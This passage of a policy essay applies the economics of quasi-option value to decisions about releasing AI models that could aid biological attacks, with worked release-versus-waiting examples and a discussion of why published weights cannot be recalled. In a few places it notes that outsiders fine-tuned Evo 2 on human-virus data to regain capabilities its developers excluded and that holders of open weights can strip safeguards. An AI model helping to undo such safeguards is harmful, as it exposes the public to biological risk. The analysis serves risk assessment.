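# Irreversibility and the value of waiting in decisions about AI-enabled biological risk

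## The decisions at issue and what "irreversible" means

Quasi-option value, a concept from the economics of decisions under uncertainty, is the gain a decision-maker can expect from being able to use later information. It is lost once someone takes a step that makes the information useless. If a planner fells an old forest this year, a discovery next year about the forest's value comes too late, but a planner who had waited could still act on it. An analyst who compares only the average benefits of felling and preserving ignores this gain and will recommend felling too often.

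Some AI systems might help a person make or spread a disease-causing organism. The same systems help researchers develop vaccines and drugs, and nobody yet knows how large either effect will be. A developer can publish such a system now, or hold it back for a while and learn more. The economists' argument for waiting depends on which steps cannot be undone and on what people lose during the delay. It gives no reason to wait if nobody would learn anything from the delay.

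### Two ways AI could raise biological risk

Policy writers usually worry about two kinds of AI system, which *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats separately. The first kind includes general-purpose chatbots, which are large language models that answer questions in ordinary language, and agents, which are similar models with software tools attached so that they can carry out tasks with many steps. The fear is that these systems could help people without training make biological weapons. The American bioweapons programme of the Second World War employed around 4,500 people, many of them technical experts. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to use botulinum and anthrax in the 1990s, had fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars, and its biological attacks failed.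 If scarce knowledge helped stop such groups, a system that gives step-by-step advice removes part of the obstacle.

Uplift measures how much of the obstacle an AI system removes. It is the extra success a person has at a task with the system compared with other resources, usually internet search. A chatbot that correctly recites a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who could have found the textbook. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for the ability of AI to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. But the experiments it reviews mostly measure uplift in the comparative sense, and they find clearer gains on digital tasks than at the laboratory bench.

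Uplift also depends on who is using the model. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask sharper questions and spot bad answers. Lone actors gain information but still have to do the physical work. State programmes start from a high level and so gain less in relative terms, though a small improvement in a well-equipped laboratory could matter more in absolute terms than a large one in a garage. A single uplift figure for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose uplift it measures.

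Biological design tools, the other kind of system, are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Stanford University and Nvidia announced in February 2025, is a prominent example. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA from across the living world. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in laboratory tests.

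Such a tool is of little use to someone who cannot build and test its designs. The worry is that it extends what experts can do, perhaps to designing a pathogen more harmful than any found in nature. That remains a worry about the future, as Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen from end to end and experimenters then validated it. They also stress that an unfamiliar sequence is far from being a dangerous organism, which would need to replicate in its host, spread and evade immunity. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used related models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up vaccine work.

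The division between AI that advises beginners and AI tools for specialists is already weakening. CRISPR-GPT, an agent system for gene editing, plans experiments and has helped junior researchers carry them out successfully, so it falls somewhere between the two. A developer who judges a design tool safe because only experts can operate it is assuming that nobody else will release an agent that can operate it for non-experts.

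### What developers and governments have to decide

The most discussed decision is whether to release a model's weights, the numerical parameters produced by training. A model has open weights when anyone can download them and run or alter the model on their own machines. CFG's *Beyond the binary* says that once a model is released this way, nobody can contain it, and other people can retrain it to get around its developer's safeguards.

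The main alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on its developer's servers and users send it requests. The developer can then monitor requests, refuse some of them, and limit or end the service. In 2025, several companies chose to host models with stronger safeguards because, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, their tests before deployment could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They made this decision under uncertainty, since they had not shown that the danger was real.

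Several arrangements fall between open weights and hosting. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models four policies for a system with both helpful and harmful uses: controlled access, a window in which defenders get the system before the public does, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each comes out best under some set of assumptions. The defender-first window matters when the debate is reduced to release or withholding, because it delays public release and then allows it.

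Many developers of biological design tools have already chosen open release. Chan and colleagues report a survey that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools that the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the same body of evidence, puts the high-risk share at 23% of the top tools, which implies that about eight of thirteen high-risk tools were open. The sample is small, but nobody can recall those eight tools. BISI adds that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in another count had any safeguards.

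A developer can also act earlier, by excluding data from training. The makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans so that the model would be poor at working with them. Other researchers later fine-tuned the model, training it further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Outsiders can partly undo the precaution because they have the model's weights, which the developer cannot take back.

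Two further decisions can be made without a finished model. A laboratory can pause a project, which it may or may not later resume. A legislature can pass a binding law that limits what developers may train or publish, and can repeal it later, at least formally. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* describes risk-management practices that are becoming legal requirements in a few jurisdictions. According to BISI, the European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act begin on 2 August 2026.

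### When waiting has a special value

The reasoning that might apply to these decisions comes from two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for wilderness recreation or open to clear-cut logging. They argued that an analyst should reduce the expected benefits of logging to account for "the loss of options it entails". Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of the circular highway around Paris, which would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices more often than they should, even if they are not risk-averse. According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), Arrow and Fisher acknowledged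 that this reasoning might also apply outside environmental economics, wherever uncertainty, information and irreversibility are all involved.

Three conditions must all hold for waiting to have value. The first is uncertainty about the costs or benefits of the options. A developer who already knew that a model gave nobody any dangerous uplift would learn nothing by waiting and would give up the benefits of release in the meantime.

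At least one of the options must also be irreversible, meaning that it removes options from later decision-makers. If a developer could easily recall published model weights, it could publish today and withdraw the model at the first bad news, so delaying would have no added benefit.

Finally, information must arrive in time for someone to use it. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* states that there is nothing to gain by delay if nobody can resolve the ignorance. A careful study of a model's dangers is useless for its developer's decision if a rival publishes an equally capable model before the results come in. A study is also useless if every possible result would lead to the same decision.

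Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the last two conditions depend on each other. If the decision-maker cannot postpone the decision, or will learn nothing by postponing it, the option value is zero, however frightening the subject. Fisher also admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages, a practice that Henry's proof shows to be wrong.

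Unlike "option value" in its original sense, quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion and is never negative. It can still be too small to matter, since the benefits people give up while a choice stays open may be many times larger.

Under these conditions, the extra value belongs to whichever option leaves more choices open, whether or not that option is cautious about technology. The same reasoning would count against a ban that no later legislature could lift.

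### Two meanings of "irreversible"

In ordinary speech, "irreversible" covers too much. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never get the afternoon back to work in. If the authorities delay an oil project in Alaska for five years, people will not have the oil when they otherwise would have. A principle against irreversible losses in this sense would forbid everything, including delay.

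Sunstein, a legal scholar, identifies two more useful ideas of irreversibility. One comes from the economics of investment, where a step is irreversible if taking it gives up the possibility of waiting for new information. This is the irreversible choice defined above. The other concerns losses that are grave and permanent, or that money cannot make up for, such as the loss of a species or a child. Sunstein's later article, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2017), describes a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or when whatever can be done is not enough. A loss can be irreparable whether or not it narrows anyone's later choices.

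One of Sunstein's examples shows that a loss can be irreparable without narrowing later choices. Suppose air pollution kills 200 people a year. No later policy can bring them back, so he treats the permanence of these deaths as part of how serious the harm is. But a regulator who delays a decision for a year can still impose the same limits on the same factories the next year.

A decision can also be irreversible without causing harm. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a protein-design model, and ten years of study find that it never helped anyone do harm. The developer could not have taken the weights back during that time, so the choice was irreversible, but nobody lost anything by it. Sunstein's equivalent is the loss of a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but calls for no special precautions.

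Irreversibility in the first sense comes in degrees. The OECD notes that a secondary forest can grow after loggers fell a primary one, and that it looks similar but has different ecological features. Sunstein suggests asking how much it would cost to reverse a step rather than whether it can be reversed. Habit and momentum also make reversal harder. Sunstein recounts a case in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, held that courts should weigh the risk of an agency deciding before it has studied the environmental effects, because administrators are less likely to tear down a project once it is nearly complete. Hosted models may be similar. A company can withdraw one at any time, but will find this hard once customers have built their work around it, so a release that the developer can legally undo may in practice be partly irreversible.

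The distinction determines where a loss belongs in the calculation. Suppose a design tool would have sped up the development of an antiviral drug, its developer withholds the tool for a year, and patients die whom the drug would have saved. Those deaths are irreparable, and they count fully against waiting. But after the year, the developer can still choose whether to publish the tool. If it had published at the start, it would have no decision left to make about the tool, whatever the year's research had found. Waiting has quasi-option value because it leaves the developer able to act on that research.

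Both sides of the argument about AI and biology can count irreversible deaths twice. Someone who favours restriction may say that deaths in an epidemic are irreversible and that caution therefore deserves extra weight beyond the expected harm, but the expected harm already includes those deaths. Someone who favours release may make the same mistake about patients who died waiting for a drug. The number of lives at stake affects the size of the quasi-option value, because information that could prevent a great loss is worth more than information that could prevent a small one. But the permanence of death does not create that value if the choice stays open anyway.

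## How the value of keeping a choice open is calculated

To calculate quasi-option value, an analyst values the decision to hold back twice, first assuming that nobody will learn anything before the next decision, then assuming that the answer will be known by then. Quasi-option value is the second valuation minus the first. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) set out a simple two-period version of this calculation for a tract of wild land that a planner can develop now, develop later or leave alone.

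### The two-period model

The planner develops a share $d_1$ of the land now and a share $d_2$ later. Development is irreversible, so $d_2$ cannot be negative. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so if developing one acre is worthwhile, developing every acre is better. Each share is therefore either 0 or 1.

The planner knows the first-period benefits, $B_1(d_1)$. The second-period benefits, $B_2(d_1+d_2,\theta)$, also depend on $\theta$, which the planner does not yet know, such as whether a plant on the land contains a useful drug. The planner wants the highest expected benefits, the average over the possible values of $\theta$, weighted by how likely each value is.

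The same set-up describes a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights. Here $d_1=1$ means releasing them now, $d_1=0$ means holding them for a year, and $\theta$ is whether the model seriously helps attackers.

Suppose the planner develops now. Later news makes no difference, because no choice remains for it to improve. With a star for the value when nobody learns $\theta$ in time, a hat for the value when the planner does learn it, and $E$ for an expectation,

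$$V^*(1)=\hat V(1)=B_1(1)+E[B_2(1,\theta)]$$

If the planner holds back and learns nothing, the second decision has to rest on averages:

$$V^*(0)=B_1(0)+\max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

If the planner holds back and learns $\theta$, the second decision can fit the facts:

$$\hat V(0)=B_1(0)+E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}]$$

The last two formulas differ only in the order of two steps. The uninformed planner averages each option's value across the possible states of the world and then picks the option with the higher average. The informed planner picks the better option in each state, and the values of those choices are then averaged.

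Choosing the better option in each state and then averaging never gives a lower value than averaging each option over all the states and then choosing the better one. In any given state, the better option is worth at least as much as developing and at least as much as preserving, so the average value of the better options is at least as large as the average value of always developing or always preserving. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. Another way to see this is that an informed planner can always ignore the news and do what an uninformed planner would have done. The news has value only if, in at least one state, it would lead the planner to do something else.

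Quasi-option value, which Fisher and Hanemann simply call option value, is the difference:

$$OV=\hat V(0)-V^*(0)\ge 0$$

The model assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann think this is reasonable for wild land, since chemists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing its habitat. The assumption fails for learning by doing, where information arrives only if people use the technology.

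### The release example

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and can release its weights today or hold them for a year. The figures in this example are invented. There is a 0.1 chance that the model seriously helps attackers. Release brings a gain of 1 this year whether or not the model is harmful. After that, it brings 10 if the model is harmless and −60 if it is harmful. Never releasing brings 0. Benefits and harms are measured in the same unit, which could be billions of dollars or anything else.

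Releasing now is worth the first year's gain plus the average of what follows:

$$1+0.9\times 10-0.1\times 60=4$$

If the developer waits and learns nothing, it faces the same odds a year later. Releasing then is worth 9 − 6 = 3, which is better than never releasing, so the developer releases a year late. Waiting is therefore worth 3, which is 1 less than releasing immediately because of the delay.

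If the developer waits and learns for certain whether the model is harmful, it releases the model in the nine cases out of ten where it is harmless, gaining 10 each time, and keeps the weights in the remaining case, gaining 0. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Quasi-option value is 9 − 3 = 6, which is the expected harm (0.1 × 60) that the developer avoids by having the news before deciding. An analyst who ignored the coming news would compare 4 for releasing today with 3 for waiting, and recommend release. Including the news raises the value of waiting from 3 to 9, so the recommendation changes to waiting.

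The simplified example assumes that a year's delay does not shrink the later benefits, that no other developer releases a substitute in the meantime, and that a developer who waits can release next year. Entrenchment, where a restriction outlives the evidence for it, would make the last assumption false.

### A charge on the irreversible choice

An analyst can reach the right answer without modelling the news by subtracting the value of keeping the choice open from the value of the irreversible option. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this deduction a shadow tax on development, where "shadow" means that it exists only in the calculation. In the release example, the deduction of 6 lowers the value of releasing now from 4 to −2. Waiting without news is worth 3, so waiting is ahead by 5, which is also the true gap between waiting for news (9) and releasing now (4).

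For cases where release looks better on averages alone, their 1989 paper reduces the decision to whether this year's net gain exceeds the quasi-option value. In the example, the gain is 1 and the quasi-option value is 6, so a year of early access would have to be worth more than six times as much to justify immediate release.

The charge behaves this simply because the choice is all or nothing. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguishes a tax on the irreversible act from the value of information, which the literature often conflates. The two are equal when the only choices are everything and nothing, but they can differ when a partial step is possible, as when a developer can share a model with fifty vetted laboratories and later with more. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some of the conclusions need changing when development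 can be partial.

Graham-Tomasi shows that in a general model with many periods and many possible levels of use, better information does not always call for a more flexible choice, and quasi-option value can be negative. Staying flexible means giving up some benefits, and it is worthwhile only if the gain from acting on the new information makes up for them. Quasi-option value is therefore guaranteed not to be negative only in the two-choice model and in models with suitable restrictions on the benefits.

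### When the test makes mistakes

A developer will not learn for certain whether a model is dangerous. Suppose instead that a year of research produces a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

Of 1,000 models like the one in the example, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. The test flags 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the harmless ones, and it passes 20 dangerous and 810 harmless. Releasing every model that passes yields 810 × 10 − 20 × 60 = 6,900, or 6.9 per model. Releasing the flagged models as well would add 90 × 10 − 80 × 60 = −3,900, so the developer withholds them. Waiting for the imperfect test is therefore worth 6.9 per model, compared with 3 without the test, and its quasi-option value is 6.9 − 3 = 3.9.

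The test's errors lower the expected value by 2.1 compared with knowing for certain which models are dangerous. Dangerous models that the test misses account for 1.2 of this loss, and harmless models that the developer withholds account for 0.9. More than half of the flagged models are harmless (90 out of 170), but the developer is still right to withhold all the flagged models, because one harmful release loses as much value as six harmless releases gain.

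Waiting is still better than releasing now, but by 2.9 instead of 5. A weaker test would narrow the margin further, and a test no better than a coin toss would provide no benefit to offset the lost year.

### The other option value

In a policy paper, "option value" may mean a different quantity from quasi-option value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck spread this other meaning among economists with their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, which is about firms deciding when to sink money into a project. Their option value is the value of an opportunity that the firm can take up now or later, after learning more, minus the value of the same opportunity offered now or never. In the release example, the flexible opportunity is worth 9, the better of 4 and 9, and the now-or-never offer is worth 4, the better of 4 and 0. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is therefore 5, while the quasi-option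 value is 6.

Fisher claimed in 1997 that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck option value are formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof and split the Dixit-Pindyck value into two parts. The first is the value of new information, which is the quasi-option value of 6. The second is the value of postponing without learning anything, here 3 − 4 = −1, which brings the total to 5. The Dixit-Pindyck value therefore includes the loss from waiting, which quasi-option value leaves out.

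Waiting can be valuable even if no new information arrives. If release this year would lose 4 instead of gaining 1, perhaps because hospitals will not have a vaccine in stock until next year, then releasing now is worth −1, waiting without new information is worth 3, and waiting with perfect information is still worth 9. The quasi-option value stays at 6, but the Dixit-Pindyck value rises to 9, because a developer who had to release now or never would choose never and get 0. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a general formula that covers cases like this one. He calls the extra 3 the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act next year even if nothing new is learned.

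Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) show in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* that the two option values are equal when a planner who expected no news would hold back anyway, provided that both calculations use the same value for holding back. If the chance of harm in the release example rises to 0.2, a developer who expected no news would never release, and both option values are 8.

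A conference paper, *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), recommends dropping quasi-option value from applied work. Its example is a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for 200 now, and next year the price will settle permanently at either 300 or 100, with equal odds. At 10% interest, building now is worth 600. Building next year is worth 545 if done regardless of the price, and 773 if done only when the price rises. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 173 and the quasi-option value is 227. The paper criticizes quasi-option value because it does not depend on the 200 the factory would earn this year, and so would stay at 227 however profitable building now became.

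That objection is fair when someone uses quasi-option value alone to decide whether to wait. It matters less if the loss from waiting is reported next to it. For AI and biology, the two should be kept separate because people disagree both about how much a year of research would reveal and about how much medicine would lose from a year without a model. A single net figure would not show which of these they disagree about. Traeger similarly finds the Dixit-Pindyck value simpler as a decision rule, but the separate components more useful for seeing the trade-off.

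The term an author uses doesn't reliably show which quantity is meant. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its cost-benefit manual, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better of two commitments, developing now or preserving forever. In the release example, this gives 9 − 4 = 5, which is the Dixit-Pindyck figure, even though the term comes from environmental economists.

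### What the news itself is worth

Quasi-option value is the value of new information to someone who has already decided not to develop this period. Fisher and Hanemann explain in their 1989 paper that this differs from the ordinary value of information in decision analysis, which is the value to someone who can still choose whether to develop.

A developer who has promised to hold the weights for a year gets 3 without the news and 9 with it, so the news is worth 6. A developer who has made no such promise can release today and get 4, so the news is worth only 9 − 4 = 5. With the imperfect test, the corresponding figures are 3.9 and 2.9.

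The lower figure, the unconditional value, is the right one for deciding what to spend on research. Fisher and Hanemann note in their 1985 paper that information usually costs something, and that nobody should pay more for it than this value. A funder who offered 5.5 for a perfect study of the model because the quasi-option value is 6 would be paying too much.

The gap can be wider than 1. Suppose the chance of harm is only 0.01. Releasing now is worth 10.3 and waiting with perfect information is worth 9.9, so the developer should release at once, and the information has no value to it. Quasi-option value is still positive, at 0.6, because a developer that waited anyway would benefit from the information.

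Fisher and Hanemann also suggest estimating quasi-option value by survey, asking the decision-maker how much they would pay for information that arrives before the next decision, given that they keep the choice open now. They admit that the question is complicated. Respondents who lost track of the condition would state the ordinary value of information instead.

### An estimate for perennial corn

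Worked estimates from real cases are scarce. Fisher and Hanemann's estimate concerns a wild relative of corn, found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, that grows back each year without replanting. If breeders could cross it with ordinary corn, farmers would save money every season. Developing the land where it grows would have eliminated that chance.

Fisher and Hanemann used simplified supply and demand curves for American corn. They assumed that in the best case the new variety would lower the price at which farmers begin to supply corn from about $1.97 to $1.25 a bushel, a gain of $6.82 billion a year to producers and consumers together. They put the chance of any gain at one in four. For development, they assumed a maximum benefit of $7 billion and a 90% chance of some benefit.

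On these assumptions, the expected future benefit of preserving the tract is $0.763 billion and that of developing it is $3.111 billion. Preserving still has a quasi-option value of $0.328 billion, because in some possible futures the corn succeeds and development disappoints, and a planner who had waited could act on that. By this calculation, the planner should develop now only if this period's benefits from development exceed those from preservation by more than $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop if they exceeded them by any amount.

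The $0.328 billion figure is more an illustration of the method than an estimate of what the Mexican hillside is worth. Fisher and Hanemann call the example partly realistic and partly hypothetical. The curves came from published estimates, but the one-in-four chance and the $7 billion ceiling were assumptions. The figures are also annual and undiscounted. Fisher and Hanemann concede that the example involves a kind of cheating, because botanists had discovered the plant before the paper was written.

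Later estimates of how much quasi-option value matters differ widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to people abroad. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa suggests that it can matter a lot. The implied price respondents put on committing now, when they could have waited a year and learned more, was over 75% of the total they would pay for the improvement. Neither study helps much with an AI model, where the uncertainty is about a rare disaster.

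### What the figure does not settle

An irreversible act can still be the right choice. Arrow and Fisher said so in their original paper, and Fisher and Hanemann repeated it in 1985 in a reply to the economist Myrick Freeman, who had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. They answered that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. In the release example with a 0.01 chance of harm, quasi-option value is 0.6 and the year's gain from release is 1, so the net benefit of waiting is −0.4. Releasing the weights is the right choice there, even though the release can't be undone.

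In Traeger's own example, the best choice depends on how much delay reduces the project's value. The project costs 1 now and later pays 4 or nothing with equal odds, so acting at once is worth 1 on average. If a one-period delay cuts the project's value by a tenth, waiting to learn is worth 1.35 and is the better choice. If the delay cuts it by two fifths, waiting is worth 0.9 and acting at once is better. Quasi-option value is positive in both cases, at 0.45 and 0.3.

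Fisher and Hanemann did agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is the product of a properly structured analysis, so nobody can estimate it separately and add it in. The OECD chapter quotes a later textbook by Freeman and colleagues, according to which a decision-maker who already plans the best sequence of choices has no reason to calculate quasi-option value, because they already know the best decision. The chapter adds that authors often wrongly treat quasi-option value as one more component of an asset's value, alongside its uses.

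Counting the quasi-option value twice can reverse a decision. In the 0.01 case, a full decision tree that includes both the year's research and the later choice gives 9.9 for waiting and 10.3 for releasing now. The 9.9 already includes the value of learning. If an analyst then adds the quasi-option value of 0.6 as a bonus for caution, waiting rises to 10.5 and wrongly appears better. Opponents of a permanent ban could make the same error in the other direction, by modelling what people might learn before the ban and then adding a bonus for keeping the technology legal.

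The charge of 6 therefore corrects an analysis that replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages. Anyone reading a risk assessment of a model has to know whether it uses such averages before adding a charge for irreversibility.

### The 0.1 and the −60

The result of the release example depends mainly on the chance that the model gives attackers serious help and on the size of the loss if it does. Nobody can measure either well for a real model, because the chance depends on who would use the model and what else they could find, and the loss depends on an epidemic that has not happened. The table varies both figures, assuming perfect information after a year and keeping everything else unchanged.

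| Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Release now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait, learn the truth | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 60 | −3 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 60 | −24 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 600 | −50 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 6,000 | 4.99 | 3.99 | 9.99 | 6 |

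*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* gives a shortcut that explains the last column. Quasi-option value is the smaller of the values of a put and a call, which are options to sell and to buy at a fixed price. In the release example, the put is the expected harm from releasing without news (0.1 × 60 = 6), and the call is the expected benefit lost by withholding without news (0.9 × 10 = 9). A developer without news chooses the action with the smaller expected loss, here releasing, and news removes that loss.

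The quasi-option value varies a lot from row to row, but the choice between releasing now and waiting varies less. Waiting gives up the year's gain of 1 and avoids the expected harm, so it is better whenever the chance of harm times the loss is more than 1. With a loss of 60, the chance of harm has to exceed one in sixty, about 1.7%. Analysts who put it at 5% and at 20% can therefore agree to wait. An analyst who puts it at 1% would release now, and evidence about uplift would have to be quite precise to show who is right.

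With the imperfect test, waiting is the better choice only if the chance of harm exceeds about 4%, a higher threshold than with a perfect test. Waiting would still be better if the base figure of 0.1 were two and a half times too high with the imperfect test, or six times too high with a perfect one.

The last row of the table has a chance of harm a hundred times smaller than the base case and a loss a hundred times larger, and the quasi-option value is the same. This is awkward because most of the argument about AI and epidemics concerns unlikely but very large losses, where small differences in a tiny probability matter a great deal and no experiment can measure the probability directly. The OECD chapter suggests that waiting may still help when nobody knows the probabilities, since research can inform them. But an analyst who wants a figure today still has to assume some probabilities.

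At a 0.1 chance of harm, quasi-option value stops increasing with the size of the loss once the loss passes 90. Beyond that point, a developer who had waited a year and learned nothing would never release the model, because the expected harm would exceed the 9 in benefits. News that the model is safe would let the developer release it and gain those benefits. Once the loss passes 100, releasing today is also worse than never releasing. Someone who thinks the possible harm is enormous therefore does not need quasi-option value to argue against release, but has reason to want research that could justify it.

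Waiting for that research has value only if the result could change the decision. If the loss is 600, a model that passes the 80% test still has about a 2.4% chance of being harmful, and the expected harm of releasing it exceeds the gain. The developer would withhold the weights whatever the result, so the quasi-option value of waiting for the test is zero.

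## What cannot be undone: released models, published data and pandemics

The release example treats publishing a model's weights as one irreversible step and represents everything that might follow with one number, −60. In practice, several steps separate a release from a pandemic, and different people can intervene at each. The table follows the chain from the developer's decision to worldwide spread.

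| Stage | What people can still do | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Change the filters, bar users, end the service | Answers the model has already given |
| Open weights | Remove copies from the main download sites | Copies on private machines |
| Published data or methods | Take down the page, restrict access to new data | What readers have saved or learned |
| Acquisition by an attacker | Refuse orders, seize materials, make arrests | Knowledge the attacker has passed on |
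| Contained outbreak | Isolate patients, vaccinate, end transmission | Deaths and lasting illness |
| Global spread | Slow the spread, vaccinate, rebuild, very rarely eradicate | Deaths, and often the pathogen's presence |

A disaster need not pass through every row. An attacker might work from a hosted model's answers, or from journals alone.

### Hosted models and the answers they have given

A developer that hosts its model keeps most of its options. It can limit or end the service. It can also update the safety filters after launch, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

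The American AI company Anthropic had to shut down two models at short notice in June 2026. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. That evening Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. It logged a normal reply at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time and an error message at 6:59. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

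Customers, including many the order did not cover, lost access to the models for nearly three weeks. But Anthropic could withdraw the models and later restore access.

Anthropic could not withdraw the answers its models had already given. If one of those answers had supplied a missing piece of an attacker's plan, the attacker would still have it. But a hosted model gives no more answers once the developer cuts off access, and a developer that keeps records can search them for suspicious requests. Someone who downloads the weights can keep asking questions for years without anyone else seeing them.

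In the release example, the developer can therefore also host the model during the year of research instead of shelving it. Hosting gains 0.6 that year, against 1 for open release, and if the model is harmful, its answers to attackers during the year do 2 units of harm. The expected result is 0.6 − 0.1 × 2 + 9 = 9.4, compared with 9 for shelving the model and 4 for publishing it now. Hosting is better than shelving if a harmful model's answers would do less than 6 units of harm during the year, and worse if they would do more.

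All of this assumes that the weights are not stolen. The International AI Safety Report, which BISI summarised, found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025, but it warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A theft would turn a hosted model into something close to an open one.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

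A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has downloaded the file can copy it. In 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to public sites. The missed test had nothing to do with biology, so the case is evidence only about how copies spread, but it shows that deleting a model within hours can be too late to withdraw it.

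Taking a model off the main download sites still has some effect. The international report behind BISI's briefing calls this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. In the release example, if the developer publishes now and can avert a share $r$ of the harm if it learns after a year that the model is harmful, publishing now is worth $4+6r$ and waiting is worth 9. Publishing now is better only if $r$ is more than five sixths, or about 83%. Delisting that prevented half the harm would raise the value of publishing now to 7, still less than the value of waiting.

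A host can fix a model for all its users at once, but a developer that has released the weights must rely on people running their own copies to install the fix. Those people can also remove the safeguards built into the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading internationally once weights are out, so a regulator in the developer's own country would have no authority over many of the copies.

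A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers consider releasing models in stages. Its example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The company could have stopped at any point before publication. Z.AI helped write the framework, so this is partly a company's description of its own conduct.

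Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced groups can run and modify them. But hardware gets cheaper and a published model stays available, so the number of people able to misuse it may keep growing for years after the developer has given up control.

Evidence of harm would usually arrive long after the developer had lost the power to respond. An attacker would have to get useful help from the model, obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and start an outbreak. Doctors would then have to notice the outbreak, and investigators would have to trace it to a deliberate act and then to a model. They might never make that last connection, because the developer cannot see how people use downloaded weights. The developer therefore cannot keep the choice open by publishing a model and watching what happens, and cannot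 rely on the absence of bad news as evidence that nobody is misusing the model.

### Data and methods in print

After a journal retracts a paper or a database deletes a file, readers still have their copies and remember what they learned. In 2017, two Canadian scientists recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, after ordering fragments of its DNA from a commercial laboratory. CSIS reports that they wanted to improve vaccines and cancer treatments, and that their success caused alarm because it suggested a small team could revive smallpox. Even if they had kept their method private, other people would still have known that it worked.

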